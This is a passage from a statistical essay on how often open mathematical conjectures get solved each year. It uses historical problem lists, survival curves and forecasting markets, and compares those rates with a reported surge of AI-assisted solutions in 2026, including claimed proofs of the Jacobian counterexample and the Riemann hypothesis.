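At 1 in 170, they would have solved about 26 of the 87. The second and third issues, counted the same way, give about 1 in 41 and 1 in 45. A few numbers are missing because Khukhro and Mazurov removed problems that turned out to be ill-conceived or out of date, but they describe these as rare. If five of the 67 were removals, the first issue's rate would fall only to 1 in 43.

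AI had nothing to do with the first issue's high solution rate. The Notebook's editors keep problems solved since the 2022 issue in the main list, marked with a star, and move those solved earlier to an archive. None of the 20 problems from 1965 still in the main list has a star, so every recorded solution to a first-issue problem dates from 2022 or earlier.

The Notebook probably understates the rate at which strict conjectures are resolved. Half of the 20 problems still unsolved are open-ended tasks: to describe or classify something, or to find the conditions under which it holds. One reads, in full, "Describe the universal theory of free groups." Such a problem can stay on the list for decades despite steady progress, whereas a single counterexample can settle a precise conjecture.

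Some of the problems were first posed before the starting date of 1965. The editors label some of the first issue's problems as well known and credit others to earlier mathematicians. Using 1965 as the start would distort an estimate of the total time the problems took to solve, but it doesn't affect the count of how many were solved after 1965.

### Why the Erdős problems are hard to date

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems of widely varying difficulty, which would be an excellent sample if anyone could date the solutions. Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year. A few months later, the site listed about 700 as open. Dividing 67 by 700 suggests that an open problem has a nearly 10% chance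 of being solved each year, sixteen times Davidson's figure.

That calculation is wrong because the site records when Bloom or another contributor learned of a solution. Some of the 111 problems had been solved years earlier. Bloom warns in a notice, which METR quotes, that a solution may be "weeks, months, or decades" older than the change of status.

At Christmas 2025, for example, Bloom's list still counted Problem 333, about sums of sets of whole numbers, as open 48 years after Erdős himself had settled it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what seemed to be the first solution, found with an AI model. A few hours later another user pointed out Erdős's solution in a 1977 paper.

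Such cases are fairly common. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used AI to go through 700 problems that the site marked as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. At least 1.3% of the supposedly open problems had already been solved, and the true share must be higher, because other people have found more. Scientific American, as reprinted by Human Progress, reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

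Forgotten solutions make past mathematicians look slower than they were until someone finds them. They are then all counted at once, which makes present progress look faster. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems shows the resolved share rising from 35.5% to 47.2% but cautions that the dates reflect when the database was updated. The rise therefore doesn't measure the rate of discovery.

METR tried to avoid the problem by dating each solution by the publication year of the paper that Bloom's site cites for it. Solutions dated this way became more frequent in 2024, before the burst of AI solutions in 2026, and METR has no good explanation for the increase. It treats the whole series as very weak evidence.

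Even with perfect publication dates, it would be unclear whether some problems count as solved. In February 2026, Bloom wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), a forum for users of the proof-checking software Lean, that for many problems this is partly a matter of taste. For example, someone may have proved a statement for all large whole numbers, but it may still fail for some small ones. Erdős also stated some problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to choose the most sensible version. The list has also kept growing since 2023. For now, the Erdős problems can't be used to reliably estimate the yearly chance of a solution in the years before 2026.

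### Experts choose the fixed lists too

A fixed list avoids hindsight bias, but someone still had to choose the problems. Hilbert and Green are unlikely to have included questions they thought pointless, and they may have preferred questions where they could imagine progress. If so, the solution rates from their lists are too high for open problems in general.

A series of posts that the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September suggests how strong this selection is. Anyone can produce open problems without limit, for example by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Tao argued that the vast majority are not worth attention, because they show no sign of leading to new insights or connections, or because they are too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach anyone much. He compared good problems to drinking water, which a country can run short of even when it is surrounded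 by ocean.

Choosing good problems in this sense leaves out hopeless ones, which raises the yearly chance of a solution, and trivial ones, which lowers it. There is no yearly chance for all possible problems, because it would depend entirely on how many questions about the digits of pi we included. Any such rate therefore applies only to problems that some group of people considered worth working on.

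The estimated rate can depend heavily on why the problems were chosen. In 1912 Edmund Landau listed four problems about prime numbers, including Goldbach's conjecture, and called them unattackable with the mathematics of the day. All four were still open at the end of 2025, 113 years later. If each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, the probability that all four would stay open that long is about 7%. Landau was looking for problems that were out of reach, and he seems to have been good at recognizing them. Four problems are too few to give a useful rate, but they show that a different expert with a different purpose could have produced a much lower one.

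Being on a famous list may also help a problem get solved sooner. The Simons Foundation describes Hilbert's problems as milestones in the field's progress, and an ambitious mathematician has more reason to work on a milestone than on an obscure question of equal difficulty. Each Millennium problem also carries a $1 million prize. If these incentives attract people who would otherwise have worked on something else, listed problems are solved sooner than similar unlisted ones.

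These influences may not fully explain why Green's list and the Kourovka Notebook have such high rates. Specialists wrote both for other specialists, and both contain many problems that would never become famous. But the Open Problems Project is a specialist list too, and its rate since 2010 is the lowest in the table. Many of its problems are to find an algorithm or a bound on how fast one can run, and these may be harder to settle completely. Its contributors may also have missed some solutions. Green had not yet marked three solutions from 2026 on his own list when METR made its count.

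### The rates that remain

The fixed lists of famous problems give a problem a chance of about 1 in 270 to 1 in 90 of being solved in a given year. A sensible central estimate is 1 in 170, and Hisano and Sornette's 1 in 100 also falls within the range. Hilbert's list alone can give that whole range, depending on how one treats the unclear problems.

The specialist lists give higher rates. Each year, an open problem from Green's list or the first issues of the Kourovka Notebook has had between a 1 in 51 and a 1 in 41 chance of being solved, three to four times Davidson's figure. Those two lists contain far more solved problems than the famous lists, so the gap is probably not due to chance. About 2% a year is a reasonable rate for the questions that working mathematicians typically write down, as opposed to those that become famous.

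Across the usable lists, an open problem has roughly a 0.4% to 2.4% chance of being solved each year. At the low end, the half-life is about 186 years, and the chance of a solution within 50 years is 17%. At the high end, the half-life is 28 years, and the 50-year chance is 71%.

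## Is the yearly chance of a solution constant?

Using a single figure such as 1 in 170 means assuming that a conjecture's yearly chance of being solved stays the same however long it has been open, so that even two centuries of failed attempts are no evidence that it is hard. That is difficult to believe of any particular problem. But a large collection of problems can appear to have a constant yearly chance of a solution even when no problem in it does, and this may well be true of the famous conjectures.

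### Does age make a difference?

Statisticians call a waiting time memoryless if how long you have already waited doesn't affect how much longer you will wait. Radioactive decay works this way, but many things don't. A book that has been in print for three centuries will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) works out when we should expect this pattern, in which things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still.

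The age-based rule that Lipton and Regan applied to P versus NP gives a problem that is t years old a t/(t + x) chance of staying unsolved for at least x more years. They point out that this rule conflicts with a constant 1% yearly chance of a solution for any conjecture older than about 87 years, and that the conflict grows with age. The rule gives a 200-year-old conjecture a 50% chance of lasting another 200 years, while a constant 1% gives it only 13%.

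A survival curve can show which forecast is closer to the truth. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line if the yearly chance of a solution is constant. It flattens if older conjectures have a lower yearly chance, and steepens if they have a higher one. Ecologists classify animals by the shape of the same kind of curve. As Ord explains, it flattens for many insects and frogs, which mostly die young, and steepens for humans, whose risk of death rises in later life.

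The conjecture data are too sparse for this test to work well. A bend in the AI Impacts curve would be easiest to see at the far end, where Bergal had few data points. The lognormal curve fitted Hisano and Sornette's list about as well as a constant yearly chance of 1% did. It implies a yearly chance of about 1.2% for conjectures 20 to 30 years old, 0.9% at age 100, 0.5% at age 300 and 0.35% at age 500. So their list is compatible with either a constant chance or one that falls by about 70%.

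### Easy problems leave first

Conjectures differ in difficulty, and this alone is enough to make the average chance fall with age. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 conjectures in the same year. Half are fairly easy, with a 2% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 0.2% chance. Neither chance ever changes. The average among the conjectures still open at age t is

average chance = (0.02 × 0.98^t + 0.002 × 0.998^t) / (0.98^t + 0.998^t)

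| Age | Easy ones still open | Hard ones still open | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.10% |
| 50 years | 182 | 452 | 0.72% |
| 100 years | 66 | 409 | 0.45% |
| 200 years | 9 | 335 | 0.25% |
| 300 years | 1 | 274 | 0.21% |

The average yearly chance starts at 1.1% and falls to about 0.45% after a century, because most of the easy conjectures have been solved by then. It never drops below 0.2%, the chance for the hard ones. Mathematicians solve half of the 1,000 conjectures in the first 90 years but need nearly 260 more years to solve the next quarter. If the chance were constant, those two periods would be equal.

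A forecaster usually can't tell whether a given conjecture is easy or hard, so its age is useful evidence. In this example, a new conjecture has a 50% chance of being one of the hard ones. If it is still open after 100 years, that chance rises to 86%, even though the conjecture has not become any harder. Ord makes the same point about a radioactive sample of unknown type. The longer it goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last.

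Conjectures presumably vary in difficulty. Ord shows that if their yearly chances of being solved are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average chance among those still unsolved eventually falls to about 1 divided by their age. Goldbach's conjecture, which is 284 years old, would then have about a 1 in 284 chance of being solved next year.

The Open Problems Project recorded fewer solutions to its questions after 2010. This may be because the easy problems were solved first, or because contributors became less diligent about updating the list.

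### More mathematicians, more attempts

The growth of mathematics should have raised the yearly chance of a solution. If twice as many people work on a conjecture and each has the same small chance of solving it, the chance that somebody solves it in a given year roughly doubles.

*Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research* (Grossman, 2002) counts how many people published mathematics in each decade from the 1940s, using the American Mathematical Society's database of publications. The number rose from 10,000 to 192,000, or about 6% a year, while the world's population grew by less than 2% a year. The number of papers rose from 30,000 to 587,000.

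| Decade | People publishing mathematics | Share of the six-decade total |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1950s | 24,000 | 5% |
| 1960s | 51,000 | 10% |
| 1970s | 97,000 | 19% |
| 1980s | 144,000 | 28% |
| 1990s | 192,000 | 37% |

Growth was fastest at the start, when the count included the war years, and had slowed to about 3% a year by the 1990s. Later figures are similar. In *Evolutionary Events in a Mathematical Sciences Research Collaboration Network* (2012), Brunson, Fassino and colleagues estimated that the number of researchers grew by about 4% a year between 1985 and 2009 and the number of publications by 2.6%, though they warned that steady growth does not fit the data well. According to *Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014), the number of journal articles rose from 76,187 in 2006 to 92,191 in 2012, about 3% a year. Science as a whole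 has probably grown faster. According to *A Century of Science* (2017), the number of people publishing across all fields doubled every 11 years from 1900 to 2015.

These headcounts almost certainly exaggerate the growth in effort on famous conjectures. In a column for the European Mathematical Society, Klaus Hulek and Olaf Teschke report that about 44% of the authors in another large database have only one publication, and that the number of established researchers has grown much more slowly than the number of authors. Many of the others may have co-authored only a few applied papers. *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics* (Agustín-Aquino, 2026) examined 401 randomly chosen author profiles and found that the most common main subjects were operations research and statistics. Number theory, which includes Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, was the main subject for only seven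 people (1.75%).

Adding researchers may also bring diminishing returns. Kang and colleagues argue that scientific and technological knowledge grows by about the same amount each year. If they are right, output per researcher has fallen as the number of researchers has grown.

In February 2011, D. Bolton objected in New Scientist to the magazine's forecast for P versus NP. As Hisano and Sornette summarize the objection, a distribution of past waiting times is a good guide only if the process that produced it has stayed the same. Mathematics has changed, because it has gained people, computers and accumulated knowledge.

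Hisano and Sornette themselves concluded that growth "essentially hides the true distribution". Part of their argument is that growth in the number of new conjectures makes long waits look rare. If that number grows at a rate a, and f(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times, then the waits on a list of solved conjectures follow

observed distribution ∝ e^(−aτ) × f(τ)

With their growth rate of 2% a year, the factor e^(−aτ) is 0.37 for a wait of 50 years, 0.14 for 100 years and 0.02 for 200 years. Because this factor decays exponentially, a list of solved conjectures can look roughly exponential even if the true distribution is not. The Kaplan–Meier method that AI Impacts used avoids this problem.

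Neither study corrects for the growing number of people trying to solve conjectures. Hisano and Sornette's simulation draws every waiting time from the same formula, whether the conjecture dates from 1700 or 1950. They used world population, which grew by about 1.8% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, and acknowledged that this growth rate was probably too low. Grossman's figure for the later twentieth century is three times as high.

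One remedy would be to measure each conjecture's age in researcher-years, each equal to one mathematician working for one year. This would give less weight to the early centuries and more to recent decades, so most of the honeycomb conjecture's two thousand years would add little to its age. On Grossman's figures, if a steady share of mathematicians worked on a conjecture that was open from 1940 to the end of 1999, half of that work took place after about 1985. If the profession had always grown by 3% a year, 77% of all the work on Fermat's Last Theorem would have taken place in its last 50 years.

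Measuring time in researcher-years instead of calendar years could also bend the survival curve. If the yearly chance of a solution stayed constant while the effort on each conjecture grew by 2% a year, the chance per researcher-year would have halved every 35 years. A line that was straight in calendar years would then flatten out in researcher-years.

But more mathematicians do not necessarily mean more effort per conjecture, because they also pose new conjectures. The number of conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's list grew by 2% a year, about as fast as world population. If the number of mathematicians grew at the same rate, there were as many per conjecture in 2000 as in 1900. If it grew by 4% to 6% a year, there were many more. Nobody has measured how many people worked on each conjecture, and famous ones surely get more than an equal share of mathematicians' attention.

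### How the two effects can cancel out

Easier conjectures tend to be solved first, which lowers the average yearly chance of a solution among those that remain, while growing effort raises it. These two effects can offset each other, producing a survival curve that looks as if the chance were constant.

In this version of the example, the 1,000 conjectures are still half easy and half hard, but growing effort raises each one's chance of a solution by a hundredth of its value every year. An easy conjecture's chance goes from 2% to 2.02% in the first year, and a hard one's from 0.2% to 0.202%. The table shows the percentage still open.

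| Age | Easy and hard, steady effort | Easy and hard, growing effort | Constant 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 63% | 57% | 61% |
| 100 years | 48% | 37% | 37% |
| 150 years | 39% | 25% | 22% |
| 200 years | 34% | 14% | 13% |

The last two columns never differ by more than four percentage points, so it would be very hard to tell them apart with only 60 solved conjectures. Yet in the growing-effort column, every conjecture still unsolved after 200 years is seven times as likely to be solved in a given year as it was at the start.

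The match depends on the growth rate. At 3% a year, only about 15% of the conjectures would still be open after a century, and the curve would steepen visibly. But the cancellation does not require exactly two kinds of conjecture. It also works with Ord's even spread of chances between zero and some maximum K. After a large amount of effort E, the fraction still open is about

S = 1 / (K × E)

If effort grows at a rate g, the total effort E eventually grows at that rate too, so the fraction of conjectures still open shrinks at a rate g. The yearly chance of a solution therefore approaches g, whatever the value of K. If real conjectures were like this, we could use a measured chance of 1% a year to estimate how fast the effort on them had been growing, but we could infer almost nothing from it about how hard they were.

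A more general version follows from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a Global Priorities Project post that uses Goldbach's conjecture as an example. In one of its models, after z units of unsuccessful work, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where a smaller α means very hard problems are more common. If effort grows at a rate g, the yearly chance settles at α × g. With growth of 4% a year and an α of 0.15, it would be 0.6%, close to Davidson's 1 in 170. No one has estimated α for conjectures, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

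A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing conjectures by both age and period. If growing effort matters, a 50-year-old conjecture should have been more likely to be solved in 1980 than in 1880. If easy conjectures are solved first, older conjectures should have been less likely to be solved than newer ones in the same period. Neither study did this, and dividing 60 solutions by both age and period would leave only a handful in each group.

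There is weak evidence that the chance has risen. Hisano and Sornette fitted a growth rate of 3.5% a year to the running total of solutions, compared with 2% for conjectures. If the chance were constant, the two totals should eventually grow at the same rate. But solutions would also appear to grow faster if Wikipedia's editors had remembered recent ones better.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the arrival of new tools

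A conjecture's prospects can also change within a year or two, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem. For most of its history, mathematicians could prove it for only some exponents at a time. Fermat proved it for fourth powers and Leonhard Euler for cubes. In the mid-nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer proved it for a large class of prime exponents, including every prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. By the end of the 1970s, mathematicians had used computers to confirm it for every exponent up to 125,000. None of this work showed how to prove it for all exponents.

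The method that eventually worked came from research on elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. In 1955 Yutaka Taniyama suggested a link between these curves and modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Goro Shimura later helped make the idea precise. For each prime number, one can count the solutions of a curve's equation using only remainders after division by that prime. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture states that, for every elliptic curve with rational coefficients, some modular form encodes these counts. The conjecture had no obvious connection with Fermat's Last Theorem.

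Gerhard Frey proposed one in 1984. Suppose Fermat was wrong, and there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with a^p + b^p = c^p for some prime p of at least 5. Frey used them to write down the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − a^p)(x + b^p)

Frey argued that this curve would be too peculiar to match any modular form. If the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture is true, every curve of this type matches one, so this curve cannot exist, and neither can the solution a, b, c.

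Frey's argument was incomplete. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what was missing, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. After that, a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving the conjecture just for semistable curves, a large class that includes Frey's, would be enough.

Andrew Wiles, a specialist in elliptic curves, set aside his unrelated research when he heard about Ribet's result and worked on the problem for seven years, mostly in secret. He announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. During the review, Nicholas Katz asked about a step that turned out to contain a serious gap, which Wiles acknowledged publicly in December. He repaired the proof in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor, and it appeared in two papers in 1995.

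In 1980, Fermat's Last Theorem had been open for 343 years, and no known method looked capable of proving it in full. A constant yearly chance of 1 in 170 gives an 8% probability of a proof by the end of 1994, and the rule based on age gives 4%. Either would have been a reasonable forecast for an informed observer in 1980, because Frey had not yet made the connection. The proof's arrival by 1994 doesn't show that either forecast was bad, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

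By 1987 the observer knew from Ribet's proof that solving a second problem, then only 32 years old, would settle Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who looked only at Fermat's Last Theorem would have given it a 2% to 4% chance of being solved in the next seven years. The rule based on age gives a 32-year-old conjecture an 18% chance over the same period. With a constant yearly chance of 1 in 170, a second independent route would have roughly doubled the probability, to 8%. A sensible estimate would probably have been between 5% and 20%, several times higher than before Ribet's proof but still well below 50%.

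Many experts would have thought even that too high. Ribet later said that he had been among the great majority who considered the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture completely inaccessible. On their view, Ribet had shown only that solving one hopeless problem would solve another. The link was useful only if somebody could solve one of the problems, but it also gave Wiles a reason to try, which a forecast based on the mathematics alone would have missed.

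Ivan Gusev, commenting on Lipton and Regan's post, suggested that a problem's chance of being solved jumps when a new tool arrives and then fades. Gusev proposed tracking how ready the methods are instead of counting years. This would be a better way to forecast when a single conjecture will be solved, if anyone could measure readiness before the solution arrived.

The yearly chance of a solution depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the problem. It can jump suddenly for a specialist and still be constant for someone who knows only the dates. Suppose the decisive tool for a problem has a 1% chance of appearing each year, and mathematicians solve the problem soon after it appears. A specialist would see almost no chance of a solution for decades, then a very good chance once the tool appeared. An outsider who did not follow the research would be right to say 1% every year.

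New tools also complicate the statistics, because one tool can help solve several problems. Taylor and three colleagues extended Wiles's methods to prove the full Taniyama–Shimura conjecture in 2001, and Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger built on them to prove another major conjecture, due to Serre, in a proof published in 2009. The usual margins of error are calculated as if each solution were independent of the others. If solutions come in groups, the margins should be wider, and a rate measured between two groups could poorly predict the rate after the next tool arrives, as the rise in AI solutions in 2026 illustrates.

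## Did the historical rates predict later solutions?

Judging by counts from fixed lists, giving each famous conjecture a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year would have worked reasonably well as a forecast until the end of 2025. In 2026, that forecast was too low by a factor of about a hundred, because AI systems began solving old and famous problems in large numbers. Most people who had been betting on this had expected it to take years longer.

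### Even odds on P versus NP

In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland gave P versus NP roughly even odds of a solution by 2024. It was still open in early December 2026.

One miss is weak evidence against their method, because things with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. Suppose a rival had used 1 in 170 a year instead. Over the 14 years to 2024, the rival's chance of a solution would have been

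1 − (169/170)^14 = 7.9%

The rival would therefore have given a 92% chance to what happened, while Arbesman and Courtland gave it 50%. A reader who trusted both equally in 2010 should now favour the rival by about 65% to 35%. This was only one miss, whereas ten such misses on unrelated problems would have favoured the rival by more than 400 to 1.

AI Impacts could have tested its half-life estimate, because it collected its conjectures in 2014 and checked for changes in 2020, but its write-up does not count those changes separately. The count would probably have been a weak test anyway. If 84 conjectures were open, as on Hisano and Sornette's list, and each had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved per year, we should expect about three solutions in six years, and anything from one to six would have been unsurprising.

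### What forecasters expected in late 2025

A larger test began on 1 August 2025, when Wikipedia's list of conjectures had 129 entries under "open problems". Somebody copied all 129 names into the rules of *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The list was fixed from then on, though not very tidy. The Kaplansky conjectures, for example, are several statements about algebraic structures built from groups, and Giles Gardam had already disproved one of them in 2021.

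If each of the 129 conjectures had a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, we would expect 0.76 solutions a year and a 53% chance of at least one.

The market covers only solutions by AI. A collaboration between a person and an AI system counts if the AI did more than 90% of the work, and most mathematicians have to accept the proof. In December 2025 the traders put the chance of at least one such solution at 13% before 2027 and 23% before 2028. They gave no deadline before the start of 2031 more than a 50% chance. A 13% chance corresponds to an expected 0.14 solutions, so the traders thought AI would solve these conjectures at less than a fifth of the past human rate.

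These prices deserve only modest weight. The market was small, and its prices were inconsistent. Traders gave a 65% chance of a solution before 2032 but only a 63% chance of one before 2033, even though the second period includes the first.

*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its members' predictions. By November 2025, 230 members had answered, and their combined forecast was 38%. Smaller groups on the site had predicted when particular problems would be solved. The table compares their dates with the dates by which a constant rate of 1 in 170 would give even odds of a solution.

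| Question | Forecast in late 2025 | At a constant 1 in 170 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve one of the 129 before 2027? | 13% | 53% during 2026, for solvers of any kind | Yes |
| When will the next Millennium problem fall? | September 2031 | About 2045 | 2026 |
| When will the Riemann hypothesis fall? | December 2059 | About 2143 | November 2026 |
| When will P versus NP fall? | September 2072 | About 2143 | Still open |

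The Metaculus dates imply a yearly chance of about 1.5% to 2% for each problem, roughly three times the historical rate. So these forecasters already expected mathematics to speed up. Their dates were closer than the historical rate would have given, but still off by 33 years for the Riemann hypothesis.

The 38% forecast was about who would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. An AI system did a large part of the work, whichever of the two results counts as the next solution.

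### Which of the 129 have fallen

At least three of the 129 conjectures have fallen since August 2025, all of them in the second half of 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is roughly that if a set of polynomial formulas stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas can undo it. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Claude had found a counterexample. Other people had verified it by the next morning in London, according to Fortune (2026). METR notes that the counterexample works in three or more dimensions, so it does not cover the two-dimensional case.

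Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. It concerns a family of puzzles for which no fast algorithm seems able to find even a poor approximate solution. The conjecture appears in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Three solutions in 16 months would not be enough to reject the historical rate. At 1 in 170, we would expect one solution in that time, and chance would produce three or more about 8% of the time. But three is a minimum, because the October release covers hundreds of problems and the titles of its papers often do not use the names on Wikipedia's list.

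Many of the year's best-known solutions were to problems missing from Wikipedia's list. In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite groups cannot approximate in a certain sense. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he had gathered from talks that this was one of the most important open problems in group theory. He adds that he had not necessarily expected to see another of the ten solved in his lifetime. That problem is about how many points one can join, each to every other, in k colours without making a triangle of a single colour.

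On 23 August Alpöge announced that complex numbers can serve as consistent local coordinates over the whole of a six-dimensional sphere. The accompanying paper is nearly 100 pages long and was written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling this sphere, in some sense, the simplest such space for which nobody knew the answer, though he was much less impressed with the paper's writing than with its result.

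Even so, the change was hard to see on the older fixed lists. METR checked five of them in August and found three problems that people had solved with AI during 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, from Smale's list, and two from Ben Green's list, one of which was only half of a problem. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

By early December the evidence was no longer weak. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

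At 1 in 170 a year, 100 open problems should produce about 0.3 solutions in six months. Thirty-two is about 109 times as many.

The ratio depends on how many of the 100 problems were still open in June 2026. If all of them were, the calculation is right. If the 100 include problems that people solved between 1992 and 2025, fewer were left in June, and the yearly chance rose even more. At most, 31 had already been solved, in which case AI and its users resolved 32 of the remaining 69 in half a year.

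Ranking by mentions can also inflate the count, because papers about a solution mention the problem it solves. A problem could therefore enter the top 100 partly because someone solved it in 2026. Using only mentions from before that year would remove this effect. The effect is unlikely to explain most of the increase, since a problem needs many mentions to reach the top 100 and six months is a short time to accumulate them.

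The increase can also be estimated without the figure of 1 in 170. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than 0.94 a year, whereas 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is at least 68 times higher. A hundredfold increase is therefore about right, though only as a rough estimate.

The historical rate fits the earlier part of the same record better. At 1 in 170 a year, a pool that always contained 100 open problems would have produced about 20 solutions between 1992 and 2025, which is consistent with a total below 32.

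AI's skill at finding counterexamples does not seem to explain the jump by itself. The results of May and July 2026 were both counterexamples, and if AI could do little else, it would soon run out of false conjectures, while the true ones would still be proved at the old rate. But djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. Gowers had already pointed out in August that the models could also prove difficult statements.

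Some people instead predicted too many solutions. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes as an example of an extreme view, expected at least a million problems to be solved by the end of 2026, including 99% of the questions then open. In early December, famous questions including P versus NP and Goldbach's conjecture were still open.

### Three hours a problem

OpenAI published the largest single batch of solutions on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. All of them came from an unreleased OpenAI model, which had tried about 4,000 problems.

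OpenAI classifies 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Complete machine-checkable proofs in Lean accompany 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. They also counted 78 counterexamples, 21% of the results, which is almost the same share as djbinder found among more famous problems.

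OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A result obtained this way would meet the Manifold market's 90% rule more clearly than one from a long collaboration.

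The model's success rate and the historical rate of 0.59% a year measure different things. About 234 of the 372 results are full solutions, which gives the model a success rate of 5.9% (234 out of 4,000). It is a coincidence that this is about ten times the historical rate.

The historical figure covers all the attempts that anyone makes on a problem in a year, and it also counts the problems that nobody touches. The 5.9% is the chance that one model solves a problem in one attempt of perhaps a few hours. To convert it into a yearly chance, we would need to know how many attempts the problem will get and how much one failure says about the next. If every attempt were independent and had a chance q of success, then n attempts in a year would succeed with probability

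yearly chance = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Attempts by the same model are surely not independent. If they were, a q of 5.9% would give a 45% chance of a solution after ten attempts and 95% after fifty. At the other extreme, 5.9% of the problems are within the model's reach and the rest are not, so fifty attempts would solve no more problems than one attempt, and the chance would rise only with a better model. The release does not show which extreme is closer to the truth.

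The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose and how much computing it used. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate of 372 in 4,000, about 9%, with 45% for the problems in an earlier announcement. The earlier problems may have been easier, but OpenAI also used far more computing on them, with up to 10,000 agents working together.

The equivalent success rate for people is unknown because journals record the proofs that mathematicians find but not their failed attempts.

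Leech and colleagues report that the release's apparent proofs cover 90 of the top 500 problems on ProofAtlas, a list ranked by importance. According to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), several language models produced the ranking by comparing problems in pairs and judging which was more important. The ranking therefore reflects the opinions of AI models rather than mathematicians, and it doesn't measure difficulty. If all 90 are full solutions, they amount to 18% of the list. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, solving that many would have taken about 34 years.

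OpenAI published all this in a day, but the attempts must have taken longer. One of the main papers, for example, is dated 30 September. A rate calculated from the release date alone would therefore be meaningless, which is one reason to prefer djbinder's six-month count.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Riemann's zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, its zeros (the points where it equals zero) all lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2.

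Before October 2026 mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, which narrows as one goes up. OpenAI's release included a 199-page proof that no zeros lie to the right of 7/8. By symmetry none lie to the left of 1/8, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. The number theorist Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction". The proof seems to have needed far more than three hours, since OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure.

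Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, along with a generalization to a larger family of functions. He had guided the model through repeated attempts for months. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a readable paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the code the next day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's, also found no errors. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the Lean community announced that it had full confidence in the proof.

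Checking the proof was much quicker than understanding it. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in more familiar language but does not prove them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Torres also describes a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, which a colleague posted on the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

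The hypothesis was 167 years old, which is not surprising. With a half-life of 117 years, 37% of conjectures should stay open at least that long. About 60% should stay open at least 87 years, the age of the Jacobian conjecture, and 87% at least 24 years, the age of the unique games conjecture. All three would have fit the AI Impacts curve well if they had been resolved in different decades.

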